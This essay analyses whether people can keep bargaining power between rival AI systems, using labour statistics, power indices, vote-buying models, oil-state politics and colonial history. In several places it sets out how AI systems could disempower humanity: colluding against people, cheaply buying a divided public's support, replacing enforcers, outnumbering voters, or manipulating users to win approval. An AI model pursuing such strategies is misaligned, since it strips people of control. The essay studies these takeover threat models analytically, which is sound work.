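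Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most important governments could lose control. If their AI systems did what they wanted, the systems would warn them truthfully of the danger, and the group would be small enough to negotiate with one another. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is technically aligned but all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

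If Davidson is right, rival AI systems or their owners would still have humans to court, but those humans would be heads of government and large shareholders, and everyone else would depend on the shareholders' generosity.

Ownership may also be less secure than a wage. Someone who loses their savings can go back to work, but a person who lives on dividends has nothing to fall back on if a government stops enforcing their claim to that income. People can also hold a title to something long after losing control of it. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, though the king has no say over how Parliament spends the money. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, when they could see what was happening and fought it.

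Davidson also expects people to notice their decline, and thinks a slow process would give them time to respond with help from AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that writers on gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, lost jobs lead to lost political influence, which leads to more lost jobs, and hardly anyone organises against it. Jedlička expects open conflict between people who live off AI and people it has displaced. Opponents of AI have already used hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data, and the newly displaced may be skilled professionals who are good at organising.

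Historically, such resistance seems to work best while the protesters are still useful. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking for nearly five months, when studios had nobody else to write their scripts. If AI could fully replace strikers, their employer could keep operating without them and save their wages.

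Davidson also tried to strengthen the original argument, and found the result more convincing than expected. Suppose about 20 leading AI companies in several countries compete, and the AI is slightly misaligned but not seeking power. People who hand over more decisions to AI get ahead of those who hand over fewer. They come to believe that handing over decisions is right, and they prefer AI products that play down the risks. More cautious people start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. Humans collectively lose influence, even though each person who hands over control gains an advantage over other people.

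### Work

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate measure of labor's share reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

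AI cannot explain most of this fall. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the bureau's measure at 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So workers had lost roughly seven to ten of the 11 percentage points before chatbots were in wide use. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop of almost a percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026, but these figures alone can't show that it did.

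Labour's share of income is also an imperfect measure of leverage, since a strike may cost an employer far more than the strikers' pay. The few engineers who keep a data centre running earn a tiny fraction of national income but could stop a great deal of business. Unemployment was still relatively low when labour's share fell to its record low, so employers evidently still needed people even though they paid them a smaller part of the proceeds.

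Work inside AI companies bears more directly on kingmaking, because those workers could slow one contender or move to another. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By that measure, the company still depended heavily on its staff. But the figure doesn't show how much human time each change took. If engineers who used to spend a day on a change now spend ten minutes steering it, the company could need far fewer of them while the 88% stayed the same. Each remaining engineer might then have more leverage, while those no longer needed would have none.

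People starting their careers may lose leverage first, as pyramid replacement predicts. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse than before, while experienced workers did not.

Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will last. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. The test is very demanding. AI could pass it in 95% of occupations decades before it passes in the last one, and an employer doesn't need an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile accountant to replace an average one. Manual work may last longer,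 but wages there also can't exceed the cost of having a machine do the same job.

People may get little warning before AI replaces them at work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how companies combine people and machines. In the model, if mixed teams do better than teams of only people or only machines, companies reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. If mixed teams do worse, the industry divides into human-only and machine-only companies. Human-only companies that make a product for $100 can then survive while machine-only companies charge $101, and disappear when that price falls to $99. Someone who watched only employment in that industry would see no decline until then.

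Workers could lose most of their leverage even if they kept their jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that unemployment would depend partly on how many people were willing to work however low the wage. Someone who works for almost nothing because machines can do the same job is still employed, but their employer would lose little if they left.

### Purchases

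Ordinary people have more leverage as customers over some AI companies than others. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that consumers supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, while Reuters reported a year later that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's. A boycott by individual subscribers would therefore have hurt OpenAI much more than Anthropic. Many of Anthropic's business customers sell to the public, but a bank's depositors, for example, seldom know which model the bank uses, so they would find it hard to punish a choice they disliked.

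AI companies also depend on money from investors. Fortune reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and that it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Such commitments make sense only if sales grow enormously. For now, this gives customers extra leverage, because leaving in large numbers could do more harm than the loss of their subscriptions alone.

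Households still matter far more than AI in the overall economy. Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, while Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report that credits AI investment with adding 1.3% to US output in the first half of 2025. AI investment plays a much larger part in growth than in total spending. When the government raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 to an annual rate of 4.3%, Axios named both AI investment and consumer spending as reasons. Most of the investment is also a bet on future sales, many of which will depend on household budgets.

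Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually do without that budget. A mining company could sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. Someone has to own these companies and want something from them, but the owners could be a few very rich people who want to settle Mars. Ordinary people would lose their influence as customers because they had lost their income from work.

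AI agents have begun to do some of the buying. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. The customer still confirmed and paid for each order. But an agent that draws up the shortlist takes over some of the shopper's influence, so sellers have to appeal to the agent. Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer product descriptions written by AI, and that preference would matter more in such a market.

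Owners can still switch off an AI agent that spends their money, but the situation would be quite different if AI systems had money of their own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels, and people cannot pay enough to keep farming it. The scenario puts this within a few years of 2030, which is very fast. The mechanism doesn't depend on that date, but it requires people to grant AI systems property without keeping enough for themselves.

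### Votes

A person's vote counts the same whether or not they have a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, uses this to answer the fear that AI will disempower people. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, whatever happens to their work.

American states have already used this power. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Paypers reported in November that New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The penalties are small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes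 at its latest rate of revenue. The laws will have more effect if companies also fear bad publicity or stricter rules.

On June 12, 2026, according to Lawfare, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. This is strong evidence that governments still have power over AI companies. It is weaker evidence that voters do, because officials acted under existing powers without a vote on the decision.

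AI companies and their investors evidently think elections matter. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. This is perhaps the clearest current case of rival AI interests courting the public, although voters may get less in return for their votes if money spent on persuasion can win them.

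People have also turned to the courts, where their economic usefulness shouldn't matter either. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. In November, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued most of the same companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. The two groups want nearly opposite things, and people still have to agree on how to use any influence that courts and elections can give them.

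Votes and court rulings have little effect unless officials enforce them, as the Cherokee found. Today a president who ignored an election would need the cooperation of many thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could take over those jobs, which would leave the formal right to vote intact but remove many of the people who make leaders respect it. An AI police force might follow the law more faithfully than a human one if its designers built it that way and nobody could change its instructions. If someone could change them, much would depend on who had that power.

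Human voters could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, AI systems first advise politicians who promise to follow the advice, then gain the right to stand for office, and finally outnumber people in the electorate. Each person still has one vote, but out of a much larger total. Since software is easy to copy, a law that gave each copy a vote could make people a minority almost overnight.

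### Losing one kind of leverage before another

Pensioners show that people can stop working and keep their influence as customers and voters. Citizens of an autocracy may work and shop like anyone else but can't vote their rulers out. So people could lose their influence as workers, customers or voters first, and the consequences depend partly on which they lose first.

If people in a democracy lose their leverage as workers first, they can vote to tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds, which would preserve some of their influence as customers. Korinek and Lockwood, whose tax formula Irwin and colleagues use, describe a stage like this, in which labour's share of income has fallen far but people are still the main consumers. A tax on consumption could support the government then. Later, in the most extreme forecasts, AI systems would both produce and consume most resources, and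 governments would have to tax AI capital directly.

If people's votes lose their power first, they can still bargain with their work, as workers in autocracies do now. They are in danger once AI takes over that work too, because nobody in power then has to replace their lost wages. Some economists think past rulers extended the vote to make their promises to the poor believable, but a ruler with a drone army would have less reason to promise anything.

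These losses may also come at different times in different countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its strong protection for workers, may absorb the shock of lost jobs better than the United States, and expects the Chinese government to control the spread of AI much more tightly. People in one country might therefore still have leverage after people in another had lost it, but that would be of limited use if the most capable systems were in the second country.

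### What oil has done to democracy

Oil-rich states allow a rough test of whether governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Greater reliance on oil exports predicted less democracy five years later, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the group of rich industrial countries and earlier level of democracy. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale.

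Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off discontent, they can spend more on soldiers and police, and their citizens are less likely to move into industrial and office jobs that help people organise. The first two resemble what Drago and Laine fear from AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought comparisons between countries could mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and the Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they found it. In their 2011 paper, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they used data from as early as 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared these countries with neighbours that had few resources. They found no general tendency for reliance on resources to lead to authoritarian rule, and many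 of their calculations suggested that it slightly helped democracy.

This is a serious challenge, because following the same country over time rules out constant differences between countries as an explanation. But the effect of oil may have changed during those two centuries. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross pointed out that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. When they allowed for a different effect before and after the takeovers, they found that oil had made a move to democracy less likely since about 1980. On this reading, oil does little harm to democracy until the money goes straight to the government. The equivalent question for AI is whether governments will collect its profits directly or get them from many companies and people who can object to how ministers spend them.

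Both sides' studies measured democracy, not welfare, so neither shows that oil states neglect their people. Oil states differ enormously in welfare. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocratic rulers who had been in power since the 1970s and about $8,000 of resource income per person a year. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

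Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built generous welfare states because they feared revolt. On this account, Omanis had leverage because they could have overthrown the government, even though it didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and put it down with drones. If they are right, people under such a government would have less leverage than the better-treated citizens of oil states.

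Norway avoided both poverty and autocracy. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, over $300,000 for each resident, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. Oil also did not ruin Norway's other industries, as some economists predict it will. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) argues that this effect is missing from the record of Norway and several other countries. Norway shows that a government can have a huge income of its own and still answer to its people.

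Norway may be a hard example to follow. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a watchful press. It found its first large oil field in 1969. By then Norwegians already controlled their government, so they never had to win control of a government that could do without their taxes.

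## What a deciding vote is worth, and when it becomes worthless

Even if people become less useful to AI systems at a steady rate, their leverage may not shrink at the same rate. How it shrinks depends on how strength determines who wins. In some contests, a party can weaken for years and still decide the winner, then suddenly lose that power without any further change in its own strength. In others, leverage shrinks smoothly and never quite disappears.

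### How often a party is pivotal

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, a government needs 51 votes, and three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 seats. Neither large party could govern alone, but either could govern with the smallest party's help.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a measure of this kind of power and applied it to the United States Congress. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them is pivotal: the one whose arrival brings the coalition to at least 51. A party's power is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

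Three parties can join a coalition in six orders. Here any two of them have a majority, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orders and therefore has a third of the power, although the largest has 16 times as many seats as the smallest.

If the two large parties are rival autonomous AI systems and the small one is humanity, the systems' growth need not hurt people at first. When winning takes more than half of all strength and each system controls 49.9%, people still have a third of the power with only 0.2% of the strength. But if the systems' shares change from 49% and 48% to 51% and 46%, the stronger one can win alone, and people's power falls from one third to zero even though they still control 3%. Their power also falls to zero if the two systems unite, since together they control 97%.

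More rivals don't necessarily give people more power. Suppose four systems have strengths of 30, 25, 22 and 20, and people again have 3. People are pivotal only if the systems with 30 and 20 have joined and the other two have not, because that is the only coalition that falls short of 51 without people and reaches it with them. That happens in 4 of the 120 possible orders, so people have one thirtieth of the power.

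| Strengths of the AI systems | People's strength | People's share of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 48 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 50, 49 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 51, 46 | 3 | 0 |
| 30, 25, 22, 20 | 3 | 1/30 |

A merger between two of the four systems would usually make things worse for people, because four of the six possible mergers leave them with no power. But if the systems with 30 and 20 merge, or those with 25 and 22, people's share rises to one twelfth. The number of rivals therefore matters less to people than whether any likely coalition falls slightly short of winning.

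A party can even have a vote that never matters. In the early European Economic Community, West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes. As the blog post *Voting power* explains, the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could not change any result. Belgium, with one more vote than Luxembourg, had 15% of the power. Luxembourg could have gained some influence if another country with a single vote had joined, because the two could have acted together.

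The index treats every order as equally likely, but in real politics they seldom are. If the parties with 49 and 48 seats would never work together, the party with 3 chooses the government every time, and the index's value of a third understates its power. If the large parties find it easier to deal with each other than with the small one, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AI systems, a third is far too high.

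### When strength buys only a chance

Wars and commercial rivalries rarely have a fixed threshold like 51 votes. The stronger side usually has a better chance but can still lose. In the simplest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength.

Let two rival AI systems have strengths a and b, and let people have strength h. If people join the first system, its chance of winning is (a + h)/(a + b + h). If they join the other system, the first one's chance is only a/(a + b + h). To the first system, the difference between having people as allies and having them as enemies is therefore

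h / (a + b + h)

of the prize. If people have a strength of 10 and each system has 50, this comes to 10/110, or 9.1%. About half of it comes from people's ability to help the other side. If they could only join or stay neutral, their choice would move the first system's chance between 54.5% and 50%, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points.

If both systems grow to 5,000 while people stay at 10, the value of human support gradually falls to 0.1% of the prize. But the prize may have grown too. Suppose it was worth 100 when the systems had strengths of 50, and is worth 10,000 at strengths of 5,000. The most that either system should offer for people's support then rises from 9.1 to 10, so people receive about as much as before while having almost no effect on who wins.

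Whether a constant payment is enough depends on whether AI makes the things people need cheaper or, as it might with land and energy, more expensive.

Mohseni derives a limit on how much competition can help people who have only their cooperation to offer. If an AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people, rival AIs should bid up to 1 − θ of their resources for human help, at which point the winner is no better off than the loser. An AI that can produce 80% of its output alone would offer at most 20% of its resources, and one that can produce 99% would offer at most 1%. More bidders would not raise the limit, and AIs that are copies of one model or run by one developer may not bid against each other at all.

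Under the proportional formula, human support of 10 is worth 9.1% of the prize whether the two systems have 50 each or 90 and 10, because only the total matters. That seems wrong for wars in which even a modest advantage usually decides the result. One way to model such wars is to raise each side's strength to some power m before comparing them. With m = 4, the same support is worth 35% of the prize when the systems have 50 each, but only 1.7% when they have 80 and 20. As m increases further, the contest becomes more like the parliament, where help is worth a great deal in a close race and nothing otherwise.

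Nobody knows what value of m would suit a conflict between AI systems. A contest to break into the other side's computers might be very decisive, since the first to succeed could disable the other, while a contest for customers would probably be much less decisive. But even a high m would not keep human support valuable once the systems had grown far larger than the human contribution. With m = 4 and two systems of 5,000 each, a human contribution of 10 is worth only 0.4%.

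### A penny for each vote

So far we have treated humanity as a single party that makes one choice. In practice, billions of people would choose separately, and a buyer can exploit this.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who share ownership of a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, and needs two of their three votes. Suppose the sale would cost each neighbour $10,000 and bring the developer only $5,000. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus another $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

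Each neighbour does better by voting yes, however the other two vote. If the other two vote the same way, the third vote changes nothing, and a yes earns a penny. If they split, a yes costs the third neighbour $10,000, but the developer repays it and still pays the penny. All three therefore vote yes, which means no single vote was decisive, and the developer owes three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours $30,000.

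Talking to one another doesn't help the neighbours, because each can gain a penny by breaking a promise to vote no. The trick also works on a committee of any size, under any voting rule except unanimity. People choosing between AI companies could face a similar problem. Customers might each give one company their data for a small discount, and together help it dominate the market, because no single customer's data changes the outcome.

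Dal Bó also identifies three conditions that defeat the scheme. If the vote must be unanimous, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate everyone. If votes are secret, the developer can't tell whose vote was decisive and can offer to pay only for the result. Two votes would then cost about $20,000, more than the land is worth to the developer. If voters can make binding contracts with each other, they can fine anyone who votes yes, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties exist partly to enforce such bargains.

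Competition between buyers also prevents the nearly free purchase, although Dal Bó notes that it can still happen if entering the bidding costs even a little. People therefore have a strong reason to want AI systems to remain rivals. If the systems stopped outbidding one another, as language models have stopped undercutting one another in pricing experiments, a divided public could become very cheap to buy.

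A buyer may not need contracts as elaborate as the developer's. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that the cheapest method is to offer small bribes openly to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway. Larger committees are cheaper to capture, which is worrying if the committee is all of humanity. Capture costs more if the rules demand a large majority and the members differ from one another. Humanity is diverse, but no rule requires an AI system to get the consent of two-thirds of humanity before it buys a power station.

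A secret ballot would protect people only when they give their support by voting. An AI system could easily see who repairs its machines, who sells it electricity and who has moved to its rival, and it could write a separate contract for each person.

### Supporters who can be replaced

A ruler doesn't need everybody's support either. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the selectorate (of size S), who have some say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition (of size W), the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy, but in a one-party state S may be large, since millions belong to the party, while W is tiny.

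The size of the coalition affects what its members get. In one of their examples, a leader has $1,000 to spend and could use it all on something worth $20 to everyone in the country, such as better courts. With a coalition of 10, the leader can instead give each supporter $100, which they prefer. With a coalition of 100, each would get only $10, so they prefer the courts. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. An AI system that needed help from most of humanity would likewise have reason to offer things that benefit everyone, such as cures for diseases, while one that needed a few hundred engineers could pay them instead.

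The size of the selectorate affects how little a leader can get away with paying. A challenger might promise to spend the whole budget on supporters who change sides. But the challenger can choose a new coalition after winning, so a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of belonging to it. If supporters care only about private payments, the formula in the paper reduces to something simple. Let R be the leader's whole budget and δ the value supporters place today on a dollar they will get next year. The leader can keep them loyal by spending

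R × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ × W/S)

and pocketing the rest. Suppose the budget is $1,000, the leader needs 10 supporters and δ is 0.9. With a selectorate of 20, the leader has to spend about $182, or $18 per supporter. With a selectorate of 1,000, about $101 is enough, or $10 each. The supporters are just as necessary as before, but they have become easier to replace.

Patience makes their position worse. If supporters are less patient, with δ at 0.5, the leader in the larger country has to spend about $503 instead of $101, because the challenger's one large payment tempts them more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that this conflicts with much of the literature on cooperation, which treats patience as an advantage.

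The ratio W/S matters to human kingmakers because a contender may need only a few people from an enormous pool. Technicians considering leaving one AI system for its rival have to ask whether the rival will still need them after it wins. If it could replace them with any of millions of other people, or with robots, their current employer can keep them by offering little. People who control something scarce are in a stronger position for the same reason. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls the chips and other supplies that an AI needs. That group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

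AI could also shrink the coalition itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of obedient AI systems running the state for a dictator. W would then approach zero.

How well the theory fits real governments is less certain. Later work by Bueno de Mesquita's group claimed that most of the apparent effects of democracy come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method used in that work produced misleading results because it left out relevant variables. Their criticism weakens the evidence for the claim, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of replacement, which requires only that a challenger can't promise to keep its first supporters.

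### Two years on the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council shows what a deciding vote earns in practice. Five countries have permanent seats and can veto resolutions. Ten others hold seats for two years and cannot serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the American aid that developing countries received in years on and off the council from 1946 to 2001. Aid rose by an average of 59% while a country had a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

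Members may receive more aid because their seat draws the world's attention to their needs, or because countries that are becoming more important get both seats and aid. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations by looking at when the aid came. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country won election. It rose by about half in the election year and had roughly doubled by the second year of service. It fell back close to its old level soon after the country left the council. A country's needs and growing importance would not disappear so quickly.

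The payments also depended on how much the council mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the council. In the third of years with the fewest articles, members received essentially no extra aid. In the third with the most, American aid to members rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million. Countries campaign for their seats years in advance and can hardly predict wars, so luck largely determined which of them served at a profitable time.

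This looks puzzling beside the power index, which, in a calculation Kuziemko and Werker cite, gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power on the council and each temporary member less than 0.2%. The temporary members' share is so low because the index includes all the voting orders in which a permanent member has yet to agree. Once all five permanent members agree, a resolution still needs four of the other ten votes, and each temporary member has a one in ten chance of casting the deciding vote. Washington may also want more than nine votes, because a war has greater legitimacy when nearly the whole council supports it.

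The study can't show that the aid changed anybody's vote, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without the money, and diplomats usually avoid votes they expect to lose. In 2003, for example, the proposed resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote, despite reported American promises of rich rewards to temporary members. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a working paper that uses voting records from 1960 to 2015, supports the idea that the money followed votes. It argues that the United States rewards countries directly when the American public approves of them, and through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund when the public is more sceptical.

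Members also faced threats. When Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait, the United States cut its aid. A kingmaker who angers the winning side can end up worse off than if nobody had sought their support.

For people hoping to bargain with rival AI systems, the most worrying finding is how soon the extra money stopped. A superpower wanted the council members' votes and paid them well in important years. But both the position and the income were temporary, and most members had no way to turn the money into something that would last beyond their terms.

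### Native nations between two empires

Native nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley held a similar position for much longer. For several generations they lived between the French and British empires, both of which wanted their trade and their help in war. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how Native people and Europeans developed shared customs for trade, diplomacy and justice, often by creatively misunderstanding each other. These customs depended on weak governments and a fairly even balance of power, so that neither side could give the other orders. Deloria, in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway*, reads White as saying that such arrangements turn into unequal conversations when power shifts decisively to one side.

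A nearby rival made the balance easier to keep. Adelman and Aron (1999) argue in *From borderlands to borders* that Native peoples could play empires off against each other in "borderlands", the contested zones between colonial domains, but lost this ability once states had fixed borders and exclusive control of the land inside them.

Britain and France courted Native nations, whose choices were sometimes decisive. Ambuske (2024) even says, in the podcast episode *The Uprising*, that these nations decided the Seven Years' War in North America. The Delawares (or Lenape) and other Ohio nations began the war as allies of France. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in October 1758, British officials promised to keep settlers out of the land west of the mountains, and the Ohio nations agreed to stop fighting for the French. A month later the French burned Fort Duquesne, their main post in the region, and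 left. The British then built Fort Pitt on the site and stayed.

France gave up its claims to the region in the Treaty of Paris in 1763. The textbook *The American Promise* notes that the powers negotiating the treaty neither included nor consulted the Native nations whose land they were dividing. Those nations were as strong as they had been before France signed, but they had lost the only other bidder for their support. According to Lumen Learning's account for students, they lost an ally, a trading partner and a supply of gifts. The British moved into the French forts, stopped the gifts almost at once and sold much less gunpowder. The change was like a vote split moving from 49 and 48 to 51 and 46, where the larger side no longer needs the remaining votes.

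But the Native nations still had some leverage, because they could fight. The Ojibwe chief Minavavana told an English trader that "although you have conquered the French, you have not yet conquered us". In 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac and many other nations attacked British forts and settlements. The Lenape cut off Fort Pitt for months, according to *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (2020), and the war settled into a stalemate after a British relief force reached the fort in August. In October the British king forbade settlers to move west of the Appalachians, and British officers gradually resumed giving presents. White's chapter *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground* treats this as a recovery of the old relationship.

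Both of Mohseni's sources of leverage are present here. The British no longer needed Native help against France, but war with the Native nations was expensive, and the threat of it was believable. George Croghan, a British agent whom White quotes, warned London in 1764 that these people would fight for their liberty even if it ruined them. A weak party gets better terms if the strong one expects it to fight regardless of the consequences.

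The recovery didn't last. The American Revolution created a new pair of rivals, Britain and the United States, and for a time Native nations could again find an ally against the settlers. After the War of 1812 Britain stopped backing them, and White ends his history of the middle ground in 1815. By then there were far more settlers, and the United States stood to gain much more from the land than it would lose in a frontier war. Mohseni expects a threat of fixed size to weaken in this way when the other side keeps growing.

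### Kokotajlo's comparison

Kokotajlo uses colonial history to argue that having several powerful AI systems would not protect people. He imagines someone in a Native American tribe who sees that the European nations have laws for keeping the peace among themselves, and hopes the tribe can register as a nation, sign treaties and be protected by the same balance of power. He calls this hope "disastrously wrong", because the Europeans fought each other constantly and still divided most of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves. He expects AI systems with different designs, owners and goals to compete just as fiercely and somehow reach a deal that leaves people out.

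Kokotajlo sees a longer pattern behind this. A tiger must be baffled when a whole band of hunters risks its life to avenge a child who is already dead, and the hunters must be just as baffled when neighbouring villages send an army after them for raiding one village. Each more advanced group could cooperate on a scale its victims didn't foresee, yet none managed to live at peace with its equals. He suggests this may be because more advanced groups also face harder cooperation problems. If so, signs of open conflict between AI systems should not reassure people that the systems can't act together against them.

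Rivals who hate each other may still make a deal. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, for example, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African land, and no African ruler took part.

The Great Lakes example fits less well. France and Britain fought until France lost, rather than settling their quarrel to turn on the Native nations, and while they fought, the nations between them had real bargaining power. The outcome in 1763 supports the warning that leverage disappears when one rival wins, but it is weaker evidence that rivals will join forces before then.

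Some deals between empires also spared the country in the middle. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave central Siam, now Thailand, independent as a buffer between their colonies. Siam lost a lot of land to both, but it never became a colony. Rival AI systems might similarly leave some power stations or chip factories under human control rather than let a rival take them. That would protect people only while the systems distrusted each other, and only in places that neither could safely seize.

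The comparison also leaves out disease. Epidemics from Europe killed a large part of the Native population, in many places before any European army arrived, so the conquest of the Americas is an imperfect test of what superior cooperation can do. An AI system might design a plague, but competing with people would not by itself cause one.

The largest difference is the source of the stronger party's power. Native nations had not built the British navy and could not shut down the shipyards in Portsmouth, whereas people build the chips that AI systems run on, supply their electricity, train them, and can still inspect them and switch them off. People therefore start with far more control over AI systems than Native nations ever had over the colonial powers, but it will help them only if they use it before the systems can maintain themselves.

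Other differences make the comparison too hopeful. AI systems could copy themselves, while European settlers took generations to outnumber the people whose land they wanted. Europeans also needed Native hunters for the fur trade, guides for their armies and food in bad winters. Native nations had decades to learn what each empire wanted and how it broke its promises. If AI systems improve every few months, the balance of power might change before the people bargaining with them have agreed on their first offer.

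## Whether competition for human approval serves people or manipulates them

A deciding vote helps people only if they can tell which contender deserves it. AI companies already compete for people's approval, and a company can win it either by serving people better or by getting better at pleasing and misleading them. Which approach works better depends largely on what people can find out before they choose.

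### A proof that rival biases can cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best formal case for optimism. It proves that a person who consults several misaligned AI systems can sometimes do almost as well as they would with a perfectly aligned one.

In Collina and colleagues' model, a user has to choose an action without knowing a fact that determines which action is best. Several AI systems know more about that fact, and each has its own goals, which depend on what the user does. The company behind each system commits to a fixed way of answering, as it does when it trains and releases a model. The user knows how each system tends to answer, questions them, works out what their answers reveal and takes the action that looks best. The companies foresee this and design their systems to influence the user. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria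 of this game, in which no company could do better by changing only its own system.

Their main condition concerns the systems as a group. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) be its value to system i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights w<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

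|Σ w<sub>i</sub> U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

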